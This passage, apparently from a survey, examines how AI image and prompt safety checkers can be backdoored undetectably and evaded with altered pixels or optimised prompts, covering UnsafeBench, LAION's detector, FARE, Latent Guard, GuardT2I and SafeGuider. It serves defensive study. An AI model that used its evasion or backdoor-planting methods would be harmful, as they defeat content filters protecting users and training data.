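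Their most general construction works for any classifier and defeats a tester who sees only the classifier's answers. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check next to the classifier and treats every input as a message with a possible signature attached. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. If an input does contain one, the added part overrides the classifier with whatever answer the trainer wants. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the difference.

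The construction does not hide the signature check, so someone who reads the weights might notice it, but they still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

White-box undetectability means the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because such a tester can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for two simple learning methods, both with a single hidden layer of random features.

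In one of these methods, each feature is the cosine of a random combination of the input's numbers. The classifier adds up the features with learned weights and classifies the input by the sign of the total. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and data and tampers only with the random combinations, drawing them from a slightly different distribution. Moving the input in one secret direction then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosines' signs and therefore the classification. Finding the tampering is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which are also the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

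This backdoor's key is a fixed change added to the input, so comparing one altered input with its original reveals the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the classifier. If so, the key gives its owner no real advantage.

### Later results on deeper networks and embeddings

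*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 paper left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for general models. One later approach hides the backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of scrambling programs, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim that undetectable backdoors can be planted in commonly used kinds of pre-trained image classifiers. Their proof relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern in noisy data. It shows that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one with random noise added to its weights.

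The theorem compares the tampered model with a noisy copy, so an operator who has the original file can still see that the weights have changed, for instance by comparing checksums. The tampering also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points in tests on small images, which a buyer with a reliable benchmark might notice. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

Bogdanov and colleagues plant a different kind of backdoor, which makes two distant inputs produce nearly the same output. This is relevant to checkers that compare embeddings. As a simplified example, suppose a layer multiplies the three numbers of an input by 0.9, −1.1 and 0.2 and adds the results. The inputs (5, 2, 7) and (6, 3, 8) both give 3.7, because the weights sum to zero and so adding 1 to every number doesn't change the output.

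Large random layers that compress their input also have such blind spots, but finding a good one in a given layer is as hard as a lattice problem. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and building the layer around it. If the layer compresses its input strongly, even a tester with unlimited computing power could distinguish it from a truly random layer only slightly better than by guessing.

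The theorem requires a random first layer that training doesn't change, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and whole-number inputs such as pixel values. CLIP's image encoder doesn't meet the first condition because training changes all its layers. The secret pattern is also random, so adding it to a picture resembles adding noise. An attacker can't use it to give a harmful picture of his choice the same embedding as a harmless one.

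### What a failed search tells the operator

These results limit what an operator can learn about a checker supplied by somebody else. No amount of black-box testing can rule out a backdoor, whatever type of classifier the checker contains. Inspecting the weights would help against a clumsy supplier but is not guaranteed in general to work against a careful one. Supervising the training is not enough unless the operator also supplies or verifies the random numbers used in it.

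A little extra training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. The 2022 paper shows how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. A supplier could apply this conversion to a backdoored checker before delivering it.

All these results describe what a dishonest supplier could do. They don't show that any public checker contains such a backdoor, and most backdoors that researchers have planted in practice have not been proven undetectable.

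### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to disable a backdoor even if nobody can find it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their approach comes from an old trick for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, including 30 + 45. A user can still get the right answer without that input by picking a random number, say 62, and having the program compute 30 + 62 = 92, 45 − 62 = 83, and then 92 + 83 = 75, all modulo 100. All three results are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 0.61, so taking the majority answer over many random choices makes an error very unlikely.

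For a classifier, the defender likewise replaces the attacker's input with random inputs whose answers determine the correct answer for the original. This works only if the true answers have a suitable structure. If they are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can query two random points on a line through the original input and extrapolate from their values. The defender repeats this with new points and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do little harm. Other versions handle polynomials and simple rules such as shallow decision trees. None of them requires access to the model's weights.

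The harmfulness of a picture is far from a linear function of its pixels. It may be closer to linear in CLIP's embedding space, where simple checkers do fairly well. But a backdoor in the encoder would already have corrupted the embedding, and the theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, which is not true of real embeddings. Small errors also grow with the number of dimensions. With 768 numbers per embedding, the basic theorem guarantees a final error of at most 0.1 only if the original checker is accurate to within about 0.0000065 on most inputs.

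Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss a 2024 paper by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, which proves that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others. In that paper, the attacker chooses the task and the input is random. The reverse seems more realistic for safety checkers, because attackers decide what to submit but not which pictures are harmful. The handwashing results cover this case, but only for the kinds of task listed above. They don't show how many real checkers could be cleaned this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

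### Guaranteeing a verdict against small changes

A certificate of robustness covers every change below a certain size, however an attacker finds it. A checker has certified radius r at a picture x if every picture less than r away from x provably gets the same verdict as x. Distance is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

Such a radius is easy to derive for a classifier with bounded sensitivity. Let the checker give each picture a score s(x) and block it if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for any two pictures

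|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

To change the verdict, an attacker must move the score by at least |s(x) − τ|, its gap to the threshold. A change of size d moves the score by at most L × d. So no change smaller than

r = |s(x) − τ| / L

can alter the verdict.

For example, if the score is 3 times the first pixel plus 4 times the second, and the threshold is 10, then L is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The picture (4, 2) scores 20, so its certified radius is (20 − 10) / 5 = 2. No larger radius can be guaranteed, because the picture (2.8, 0.4) is 2 away and scores exactly 10.

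The same argument works for a checker that measures cosine similarity, if one can bound how far the encoder moves an embedding. Scale all embeddings to length 1. The similarity to a stored concept then changes by no more than the distance the embedding moves. A picture with similarity 0.25 and a threshold of 0.20 has a gap of 0.05. If the encoder's sensitivity were 2 (an invented figure), the radius would be 0.025. The bound for a deep encoder may be far larger, which would make the guarantee too small to be useful. (Stable Diffusion's filter would need extra care, because its special care concepts can suddenly change the thresholds.)

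### What the guarantee costs

If a harmful picture and a harmless one are less than 2r apart, no checker can classify both correctly and have a certified radius of r at each. The point halfway between them is within r of both, so the checker would have to label it both harmful and harmless.

*Randomised smoothing* offers a guarantee for any classifier, even one the operator doesn't trust. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and uses the average answer. If the input is a single number and the noise is spread evenly between −w and w, moving the input by d replaces at most a share d/(2w) of the noisy copies. The average therefore has a sensitivity of at most 1/(2w), which falls as the noise increases.

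Suppose that only inputs between 4 and 5 are harmful, and that the original classifier is perfect. The smoothed classifier blocks an input if more than half of its noisy copies are harmful. The table shows what happens at 4.5, in the middle of the harmful range.

| Noise range w | Share of copies harmful | Smoothed verdict | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | harmful | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 67% | harmful | 0.25 |
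| 2 | 25% | harmless | 1.00 |

With the widest noise, the classifier misses every harmful input, and its certified radius for a wrong verdict is largest, at 4.5. The certificate guarantees only that the verdict won't change within that radius, so it doesn't help when the verdict is wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off in 2022. If the ground truth and the input distribution are smooth enough, smoothing adds only a limited error, which grows with the amount of noise, though they give no measured figures. Limiting sensitivity doesn't always reduce accuracy, and Bogdanov and colleagues cite work in which it improved quality. Only experiments can show how much accuracy robust encoders lose on real pictures.

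Smoothing protects against a hidden backdoor only if the trigger makes a small enough change. A supplier who knows how much noise the operator will add can plant a backdoor whose trigger makes a larger change. According to the 2024 paper on backdoor removal, a supplier can also mislabel an entire neighbourhood around a chosen input. Almost all the noisy copies then get the wrong label, so smoothing preserves the error.

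Undetectable backdoors also limit certification. In the random-feature construction, every input to the backdoored classifier has a nearby input with the opposite verdict, so no sound method can certify the classifier against changes of that size. An efficient, sound method that could certify honest classifiers against such changes would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any such method must therefore fail on most honest classifiers too, even if they are robust.

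A missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists, and a certificate for one picture doesn't show how many others are vulnerable. The choice of distance also matters. A viewer would hardly notice a detailed picture shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift can produce a large Euclidean change that a small certified radius wouldn't cover.

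## Laboratory tests of image checkers under altered images

A laboratory test, unlike a certificate of robustness, covers only the changes that the researchers tried. It can prove that a checker is vulnerable with one successful attack, but it can't prove that the checker is robust, because the attacks that failed may have been weak.

### Seven checkers under attack

The broadest test is in UnsafeBench, which Qu and colleagues published at the security conference CCS in 2025. They searched the LAION-5B collection and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, for 158 terms related to unsafe content. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures. After dropping those they couldn't classify, they had 6,098 safe pictures and 4,048 unsafe ones. The labellers' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, is 0.47 in the preprint and 0.697 in the published version, although both versions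 report the same numbers of pictures. Under either figure, some of the labels treated as correct are debatable.

Qu and colleagues compared eight checkers and attacked all of them except GPT-4V. In each round, they took 500 pictures that a checker had judged correctly, altered them, and measured the share of verdicts that stayed correct, called robust accuracy. Every checker therefore starts at 100% before the pictures are altered, however many mistakes it makes on ordinary pictures. For example, a checker that catches 80% of unaltered harmful pictures and keeps 65% of its correct verdicts under attack would catch about 0.8 × 0.65 = 52% of altered ones.

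The tests used four kinds of alteration, all with the same limit on how much any pixel value could change. A viewer would hardly notice any of them. One was random noise, and the other three used the checker's gradients. FGSM takes a single step in the direction that most increases the checker's error. PGD takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe".

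Random noise is a much weaker test than the others. Suppose a checker adds up 10,000 pixel values, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1, and each value can move by e. An attacker who knows the weights can shift the total by 10,000e by raising the first half and lowering the second. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 100e, since 100 is the square root of 10,000.

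Six of the seven checkers kept at least 99.5% of their correct verdicts on real-world pictures under random noise. LLaVA kept 94.5%, so its answers are a little unstable even without an attacker. The averages Qu and colleagues report include random noise as one of four tests, which adds about 0.25 to every checker's score regardless of how it handles the real attacks. The table leaves out the random noise test.

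| Checker | Reported average, real-world pictures | Three attacks only, real-world | Three attacks only, AI-generated | Most damaging attack, real-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 0.417 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.507 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.001 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.413 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
| LAION's detector | 0.507 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| NudeNet | 0.299 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
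| LLaVA | 0.725 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.458 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.563 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.163 |

Even the corrected averages overstate how well the checkers resist attack, because they cover three methods and an attacker would use the most effective one. The last column is therefore closer to what a checker would face. Under PGD, each of the five older checkers kept at most 0.3% of its correct verdicts, whether the pictures were real-world or AI-generated.

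This weakens Qu and colleagues' conclusion that checkers built on a large pre-trained model such as CLIP are more robust than one trained from scratch, like NudeNet. The advantage of CLIP is mostly limited to single-step attacks such as FGSM, under which NudeNet scored 0.105 on real-world pictures and the four CLIP-based checkers scored between 0.497 and 0.707. Under PGD, all five fail. Under DeepFool, Stable Diffusion's CLIP-based filter did worse than NudeNet.

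Their finding that AI-generated pictures are easier to alter so that a checker changes its verdict is better supported, except for InstructBLIP. The older checkers tend to be less confident about these pictures, which therefore lie closer to the boundary between the two verdicts. The AI-generated column is the relevant one for an image generator's checker.

### How far to trust the vision-language results

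The two vision-language models in the table, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, look much more robust than the other checkers, but the attacks on them were also harder to carry out. An attacker can defeat an ordinary checker by pushing its score across a threshold. Because a vision-language model produces a sentence instead of a score, Qu and colleagues had to push its wording towards the opposite verdict.

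PGD seems to have worked poorly against LLaVA. It was the most damaging attack on nearly all the older checkers, yet LLaVA kept 71.2% of its verdicts on real-world pictures under PGD and only 45.8% under DeepFool. PGD takes many steps and had the same limit on changes as DeepFool, so it probably got stuck, and a better attack may be possible. The 45.8% is best read as an upper limit on the share of verdicts LLaVA would keep, because an attacker who tried all three methods on every picture would do at least as well as with DeepFool alone, and probably better.

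The scores also mix two kinds of failure. The 500 pictures in each round could include safe ones that the attack caused the checker to label "unsafe", as well as unsafe ones that it caused the checker to label "safe". So a robust accuracy of 0.458 doesn't show how many harmful pictures would get through.

Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their labelled pictures to make PerspectiveVision. Its average robust accuracy on pictures held back from training was 0.952. Without the random noise, it was 0.94 on those pictures and 0.89 on a separate set of AI-generated pictures. The improvement from 0.65 is surprising because the training data, as the paper describes it, contained no altered pictures, and training on ordinary pictures doesn't usually make a model resistant to deliberate changes.

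So it matters whether anyone tried an adaptive attack on the new model, and the paper's main text describes none. It says the researchers used the same set-up as before, which suggests that they recomputed the three standard attacks against the new model. That is a better test than reusing images that had fooled the old one. But PerspectiveVision answers in a new format, with a verdict and a category of harm. If the attacks still pushed the model towards the old wording, their target may have been a sentence that it hardly ever produces.

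A model's gradients can also fail to guide an attacker to an alteration that would work, which researchers call gradient masking. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) reports several checks for this on encoders trained to resist alteration. Allowing larger and larger changes eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as it should if the attack works. Giving the attack ten times as many steps left accuracy at 74.3% for the kind of change the encoders had been trained against. An attack that needs no gradients found no new failures. The main text on PerspectiveVision reports no such checks. The 0.952 could reflect real resistance, since fine-tuning may have moved the pictures further from the boundary, but for now it mostly describes how three standard attacks performed.

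### Training an encoder on altered pictures

Croce and colleagues changed the encoder itself, using *adversarial fine-tuning*. During training, an attack makes the most damaging change it can to each picture within a limit, and the encoder's weights are then adjusted to reduce the damage.

In the version that worked best for detecting unsafe images, called FARE, a frozen copy of the original encoder supplies the target. Write φ₀(x) for the original embedding of a picture x, φ for the encoder in training, and δ for an alteration within the limit. The loss for that picture is

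max over δ of |φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)|²

The attack searches for the δ that moves the new embedding furthest from the original, and training reduces that distance, with no need for labeled images.

A toy encoder shows how this can help without changing the embeddings of ordinary pictures. Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the original embedding is the single number x₁ + 5x₂. In ordinary pictures, x₂ is always a fifth of x₁, so a new encoder that computes 2x₁ gives them the same embeddings. The picture (1, 0.2), for example, gets 2 either way. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can move the original embedding by 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6 but the new one by only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.04. The attack is weaker because the new encoder no longer relies heavily on x₂, a faint signal that was easy to fake, and gets the same information from the stronger signal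 x₁.

Croce and colleagues suspect that something similar happens inside CLIP, and that the features that survive are closer to the ones people notice. They base this on tests in which people had judged which of two pictures looked more like a third. One version of CLIP matched these judgments 87.2% of the time before adversarial fine-tuning and 90.6% after.

The encoder was tested in a very simple image checker that stores the embeddings of 1,500 labelled pictures, a third of them neutral, a third pornographic and a third in between. The checker gives a new picture the label of the stored picture it most resembles. The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored pictures, and pushed each altered picture towards 16 other examples of the target class.

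With ordinary CLIP, this checker recognised 91.6% of unsafe pictures before alteration and 4.2% afterwards. With the fine-tuned encoder, it recognised 92.2% before and 75.0% afterwards. Accuracy on unaltered safe pictures fell only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.6%. The attack was strong, allowing changes twice as large as those in the encoder's training and about three times as large as those in UnsafeBench.

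How much accuracy the checker loses on unaltered pictures depends on how its encoder was trained. An alternative method called TeCoA trains the encoder to keep naming objects correctly, using labels from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. This training may discard information that matters for detecting nudity, and with TeCoA the checker recognised only 79.0% of unaltered unsafe pictures. LipSim, which has certified robustness, recognised 62% to 66% before alteration, depending on the version, and about 26% afterwards. This doesn't contradict LipSim's certificate, which limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, whereas the test limited the change to each pixel. The robust encoders, including FARE, also lost accuracy on ordinary object recognition.

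A better attack might also push the 75.0% down. The attacker aimed at the average of 16 examples, but the verdict changes if the closest stored picture is a safe one. An attacker who knew the stored pictures could target the safe one that is easiest to match. The checks for gradient masking don't settle this, because Croce and colleagues ran them on the task of comparing pictures, which involves no hidden collection.

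The robust encoder's embeddings reveal much about the original images, which matters for any checker that stores them. Starting from a plain grey image, Croce and colleagues adjusted the pixels until the encoder gave nearly the same embedding as some other picture. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise. With the robust encoder, it showed the other picture's subject and colours, and sometimes small details such as text, although the embedding held only 640 numbers. They present this as an advantage because it lets people see what the encoder treats as similar. It might also help outsiders work out what the unexplained embeddings in a filter stand for, which Rando and colleagues did with some effort for Stable Diffusion's filter. But a checker that stored robust embeddings of abuse images would be storing something close to rough copies of them.

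### The LAION detector, step by step

LAION's detector is a good test case because LAION used it to clean up a real dataset, LAION-5B. LAION trained the detector's small network, which reads CLIP embeddings, on 240,000 pictures. The detector led to the removal of 176 million images, about 3% of the collection. Anyone who could fool it might get pornography into the next version of the dataset.

Croce and colleagues measured how many unsafe pictures the detector catches as the attacker learns more about it.

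| What the attacker knows | Unsafe pictures caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered pictures) | 99.6% |
| CLIP's encoder, but not the small network | 28.2% |
| The whole detector | 0% |

The middle row shows the grey-box case. Keeping the small network secret helps a little, but the attacker defeated most of the protection without it by moving the image's embedding towards those of safe pictures. The embedding is the network's only input, so the network usually classified the altered images as safe.

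For LAION's own detector, the bottom row is the realistic one. Qu and colleagues, who list it among the open-source checkers, attacked the complete model. Under their strongest attack, it kept 0.1% of its correct verdicts on real-world pictures, with a stricter limit on how much the pictures could be changed. Two groups using different pictures and attacks thus got nearly the same result, which makes this one of the best-supported findings about any image checker.

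As a quick remedy, Croce and colleagues combined the detector with a checker that uses the robust encoder, rejecting an image if either part classifies it as unsafe. This test leaves out the in-between class, so the robust checker's figures differ from the earlier ones.

| Checker | Safe accepted, unaltered | Unsafe caught, unaltered | Safe accepted, altered | Unsafe caught, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
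| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Stored pictures, ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Stored pictures, robust CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| LAION's detector joined to robust CLIP | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The 91.0% is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers made no picture designed to fool both parts at once. They attacked each part separately, which produced two altered versions of every unsafe picture, and counted a success for the defence if either part caught the version aimed at it.

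Croce and colleagues call the result a lower bound on robustness, and their reasoning holds for unsafe pictures. If one part catches a picture even after the best attack on that part, no single alteration can get the picture past the combined system. If separate attacks fool both parts, the combined system may still catch the picture, because the alteration that fools one part might not fool the other. Real robustness could therefore be higher than 91.0%.

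The 91.0% is a lower bound only for an attacker who, as in these tests, knows just the encoders. An attacker who knows the whole LAION detector can fool it every time, which lowers the bound to the 82.8% that the robust checker achieves alone. That figure assumes that the attacker doesn't know the stored pictures. A test in which the attacker knows both parts fully and aims one alteration at both would show how robust the joined system is.

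### Making safe pictures look unsafe

The joined system accepts only 9.3% of altered safe pictures. It rejects a picture when either part does, so an attacker who wants a harmless picture blocked has to fool only one of them. The attacker can choose whichever of the two tested alterations works. The 9.3% is therefore an upper bound on acceptance rather than a "lower bound", since a stronger attack could only reduce it. An attacker with full knowledge of the LAION detector would reduce it to zero by making that detector reject every safe picture.

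The opposite rule would block a picture only if both checkers flag it. Based on the figures in the table, this rule would accept at least 60.2% of altered safe pictures (13.1 + 56.4 − 9.3) but catch only 20.0% of altered unsafe ones (28.2 + 82.8 − 91.0). Combining two weak checkers still means trading one kind of error for the other. The robust checker on its own is the only one in the table that does moderately well on both safe and unsafe altered pictures, though it is noticeably worse at accepting safe ones than at catching unsafe ones.

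Croce and colleagues accept the loss of safe pictures because they think that harmful ones in a training set are much worse. For a training set that is a reasonable view. It does have a cost without any attack, since the share of unaltered safe pictures that the system rejects rises from 1.8% to 10.4%. If those rates held across LAION-5B, which they may well not, the joined system would throw out roughly 490 million more harmless pictures than LAION's detector alone. (The 10.4% is slightly puzzling. If the two parts reject 1.8% and 7.8% of the same pictures, together they can't reject more than 9.6%.)

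Altering a harmless picture so that a filter blocks it makes more sense against automatic collection of pictures from the web than on a user's own upload, where it would only spoil his request. Somebody who wanted to keep a person, a protest or a rival's product out of future training data could spread altered copies that look normal to people but that the filter classifies as pornographic. A photographer could use the same technique to keep her work out of a training set.

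On a hosted generator, an attacker can block other people's pictures this way only if they can alter those pictures. But if the checker's verdicts count against an account, an attacker could publish an altered picture as a template or reference photograph, and innocent users who upload it could be penalized. Neither paper tests anything like this.

### Who can reach the pixels

All these tests give the attacker control over the pixels that the checker reads. Most users of a hosted generator lack that control, because they can edit an image only after the checker has passed it.

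Users who run a downloaded generator can switch off its checker, so they have no reason to alter images subtly to evade it. Pixel attacks matter most when someone submits an image to a checker that someone else controls.

Uploads for editing are one such case. ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, checks uploaded pictures as well as prompts. An altered photograph might get past the upload check, but the finished picture must pass another. The generator has redrawn the image by then, which probably destroys much of the alteration, so the second check would be run on a fairly ordinary harmful picture. The attack would be more useful if merely having the upload in the system is harmful, or if the edited picture is harmful only because of what the upload shows. A social network that screens its users' posts faces a simpler version of the problem, because the altered picture is itself the end product.

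The laboratory set-up is most realistic in the other case, the filtering of training data. The attacker controls the pictures on his own website, the detector may be public, and there may be no second check. He also has plenty of time, since the altered pictures can stay online until somebody collects them.

The tests leave out some practical obstacles to an attack. Croce and colleagues altered pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of their encoders. Pictures on the web are usually larger, and whoever collects them shrinks them and often compresses them before an encoder processes them. This may weaken an alteration, though an attacker who knows the procedure can take it into account.

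A user of a hosted generator can still influence the pixels indirectly, through the prompt. To succeed, the prompt would have to make the generator draw something that people recognise as forbidden but the checker fails to flag. Prompts give an attacker much less precise control than editing pixels, because the attacker can't set each pixel's value, so a checker that fails every pixel test may still do reasonably well against prompts.

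Espresso, an image filter that Das, Duddu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a defence for this situation. It compares CLIP's embedding of the finished picture with the embeddings of two texts, one for the forbidden concept and one for an acceptable counterpart, and classifies the picture by which text is closer. This resembles Q16, except that the developer chooses the concept. Fine-tuning moves the two texts' embeddings further apart, which is meant to make pictures harder to misclassify. Das, Duddu and colleagues claim that the filter is robust to prompts written to evade it. That claim is more relevant to a hosted service than the pixel tests are, but it can't be compared with the scores in UnsafeBench, and a company can't infer from it how Espresso would handle altered uploads.

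Vision-language checkers with a robust encoder are worth testing in both ways. FARE keeps the new embeddings close to the original ones, so its encoder can replace CLIP's inside a larger model without retraining the rest. This might give LLaVA some of the resistance that Qu and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning, and there would be a clearer reason to trust it.

### Weakening a detector that guides training

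Detectors are also used where no user supplies a picture. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, used NudeNet to help erase nudity from a generator. They found that after such erasure, a generator can look safe from one random starting point but produce nudity from another with the same prompt. They generated pictures from 20 starting points at a time, used NudeNet to score each picture for nudity, and concentrated the training on the starting points with the highest scores.

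The experiment used 200 prompts with 20 starting points each. After ordinary erasure with ESD, a detector other than NudeNet still found nudity in 510 of the 4,000 pictures. With NudeNet's guidance, it found nudity in 201. When the pictures given to NudeNet were corrupted until its confidence began to drop, the guided method reportedly still did better than ordinary erasure.

This is reassuring about accidents but is only weak evidence about attacks. In UnsafeBench, NudeNet kept all its correct verdicts on real-world pictures under random noise but none under PGD attacks. An attacker would have trouble reaching this training process anyway, since all the pictures come from the generator and stay on the developer's machine. He would have to tamper with NudeNet or the software around it.

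NudeNet's ordinary blind spots are a more likely problem. If four starting points all lead to nudity and NudeNet scores the pictures 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the method divides each score by the average, 0.4, to set how much each picture counts in training. The resulting weights are 2.25, 1.5, 0.25 and 0. The picture that NudeNet misses contributes nothing, so the training does not directly target that kind of nudity, and a test that also used NudeNet would miss it again. Komaei Koma and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the results with a different detector and having people check 2,000 pictures for each method. The people's judgments closely matched the detector's.

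## Laboratory tests of prompt checkers that read text embeddings

Users of a hosted generator choose every word of the prompt but can rarely alter an image's pixels before a checker reads them. The simplest prompt checkers compare the prompt with a list of forbidden words. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) give Midjourney as an example in *Latent Guard*.

### From word lists to embeddings

A word list takes little compute, and anyone can see what it covers, but a synonym is enough to get past it. Liu and colleagues tested several checkers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. The last column of the table gives the results for prompts in which an optimiser had replaced the harmful words with text that has nearly the same embedding.

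| Checker | Accuracy, listed words | Accuracy, synonyms | Accuracy, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

A simple similarity check did little better than the word list at catching the synonyms, even though similar meanings lie close together in CLIP's space. This is because a prompt's embedding reflects all its words, and "a man gets murdered" shares most of its words with "a man gets kissed".

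Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of the generator's text encoder, which stays unchanged. For each forbidden concept, the layer gives more weight to the words of the prompt that relate to that concept, then computes a new embedding. The checker blocks the prompt if this embedding is close enough to that of any forbidden concept. Liu and colleagues trained the layer on harmful prompts paired with harmless counterparts, like the two sentences above. The trained checker ranked a random harmful prompt that used a synonym above a random harmless one 91.4% of the time, compared with 60.7% when the harmless counterparts were left out of training.

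An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining the checker, and accuracy was about the same on 145 concepts left out of training. But the checker depends on someone thinking of the right concepts. On another set of prompts, removing half the list cut accuracy from 79.4% to 60.0%.

The attacker in the last column knows the generator's text encoder but not Latent Guard. This favours Latent Guard, because the attack reproduces the harmful embedding that the checker looks for. The paper's main tests include no attack aimed at Latent Guard.

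Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disciplined Diffusion* that a black-box attacker, who sees only whether a prompt passes, can get past a similarity threshold by repeatedly adjusting the prompt until it scores just below. Their alternative compares the prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless examples. It then edits the offending part of the picture instead of refusing, so the attacker doesn't get a clear yes or no.

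A checker with its own encoder has another weakness. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) finds that filters and generators represent the same prompt differently, so a prompt can look less risky to the filter while keeping its meaning for the generator. The usual proposal for closing this gap is to have the checker read the generator's text embedding, as Latent Guard does.

### Turning the embedding back into words

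In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn the generator's text embedding back into a sentence. The model returns ordinary prompts almost unchanged. If an attacker has optimised a string of odd words to produce a harmful picture, the model returns a description of something close to that picture.

GuardT2I then runs two checks. One looks for 25 forbidden words in the reconstructed sentence, and the other measures how similar the sentence is to the original prompt. The similarity check alone performed almost as well as both checks together, averaging 94.6% compared with 95.6% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The word list alone averaged 59.7%. So GuardT2I mostly detects prompts whose words and embedding disagree. Its training needed no examples of attacks.

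This design should have more trouble with a harmful request in ordinary language, which can come back unchanged and leave only the word list to catch it. The results fit this. With a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, attacks succeeded 11.68% of the time on average over five collections, but 26.4% of the time on the sexual prompts from I2P, which people had written by hand. (The paper's running text gives 8.75% as the average, but that is the figure for a single collection.)

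### SafeGuider

CLIP's text encoder gives the generator a table with 77 rows of 768 numbers. Each word or word fragment has its own row, as do the markers for the start and end of the prompt, and padding fills the rest. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a checker that reads only the row for the end marker. They chose this row because the encoder gathers information from the whole prompt there. When they plotted the end-marker rows, harmless prompts and attacks formed separate clusters.

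A small three-layer network turns the row into a safety score p between 0 and 1, and a prompt passes if its score is above 0.5. Qi and colleagues trained the network on about four fifths of a set of 19,860 prompts. Of these, 9,275 were harmless captions, and the rest were attacks of two kinds. Some reworded a harmful request in innocent language, and others were nonsense strings with a harmful embedding. Training minimises

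−(average of ln p over harmless prompts) − (average of ln(1 − p) over attacks)

A score of 0.9 therefore adds about 0.11 to the average for a harmless prompt but 2.30 for an attack.

When a prompt fails the check, SafeGuider tries deleting words instead of refusing it. It looks for a shortened prompt that has a safety score of at least 0.8 and whose end row has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. To use invented figures, suppose someone asks for a corpse beside a lake at dawn, which scores 0.2. Deleting "corpse" gives a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7, while deleting "lake" as well gives 0.95 and 0.4. Only the first version meets both conditions, so the user gets an image of a lake at dawn.

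Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider and GuardT2I on prompts they had held back from SafeGuider's training and on collections they had not used in that training at all. The first six rows of the table show the share of sexual attack prompts that each checker missed, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts that each flagged.

| Test prompts | SafeGuider | GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings, familiar source | 2.05% | 26.33% |
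| Nonsense strings, familiar source | 1.12% | 17.70% |
| Rewordings, I2P | 5.48% | 25.46% |
| Rewordings, second new source | 2.78% | 6.50% |
| Nonsense strings, P4D | 0.46% | 11.01% |
| Nonsense strings, second new source | 0.01% | 0.82% |
| Harmless captions, familiar source | 0.70% | 72.83% |
| Harmless captions, new source | 0.15% | 47.66% |

(The 0.01% probably stands for zero, since the other figures in that row fit a collection of only about 243 prompts.)

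SafeGuider missed at most 1.40% of attacks with other themes, such as violence and hate. The abstract gives 5.48% as the highest miss rate in any scenario, but this holds only for Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the newer generator FLUX.1, SafeGuider missed 6.44% of I2P's sexual prompts.

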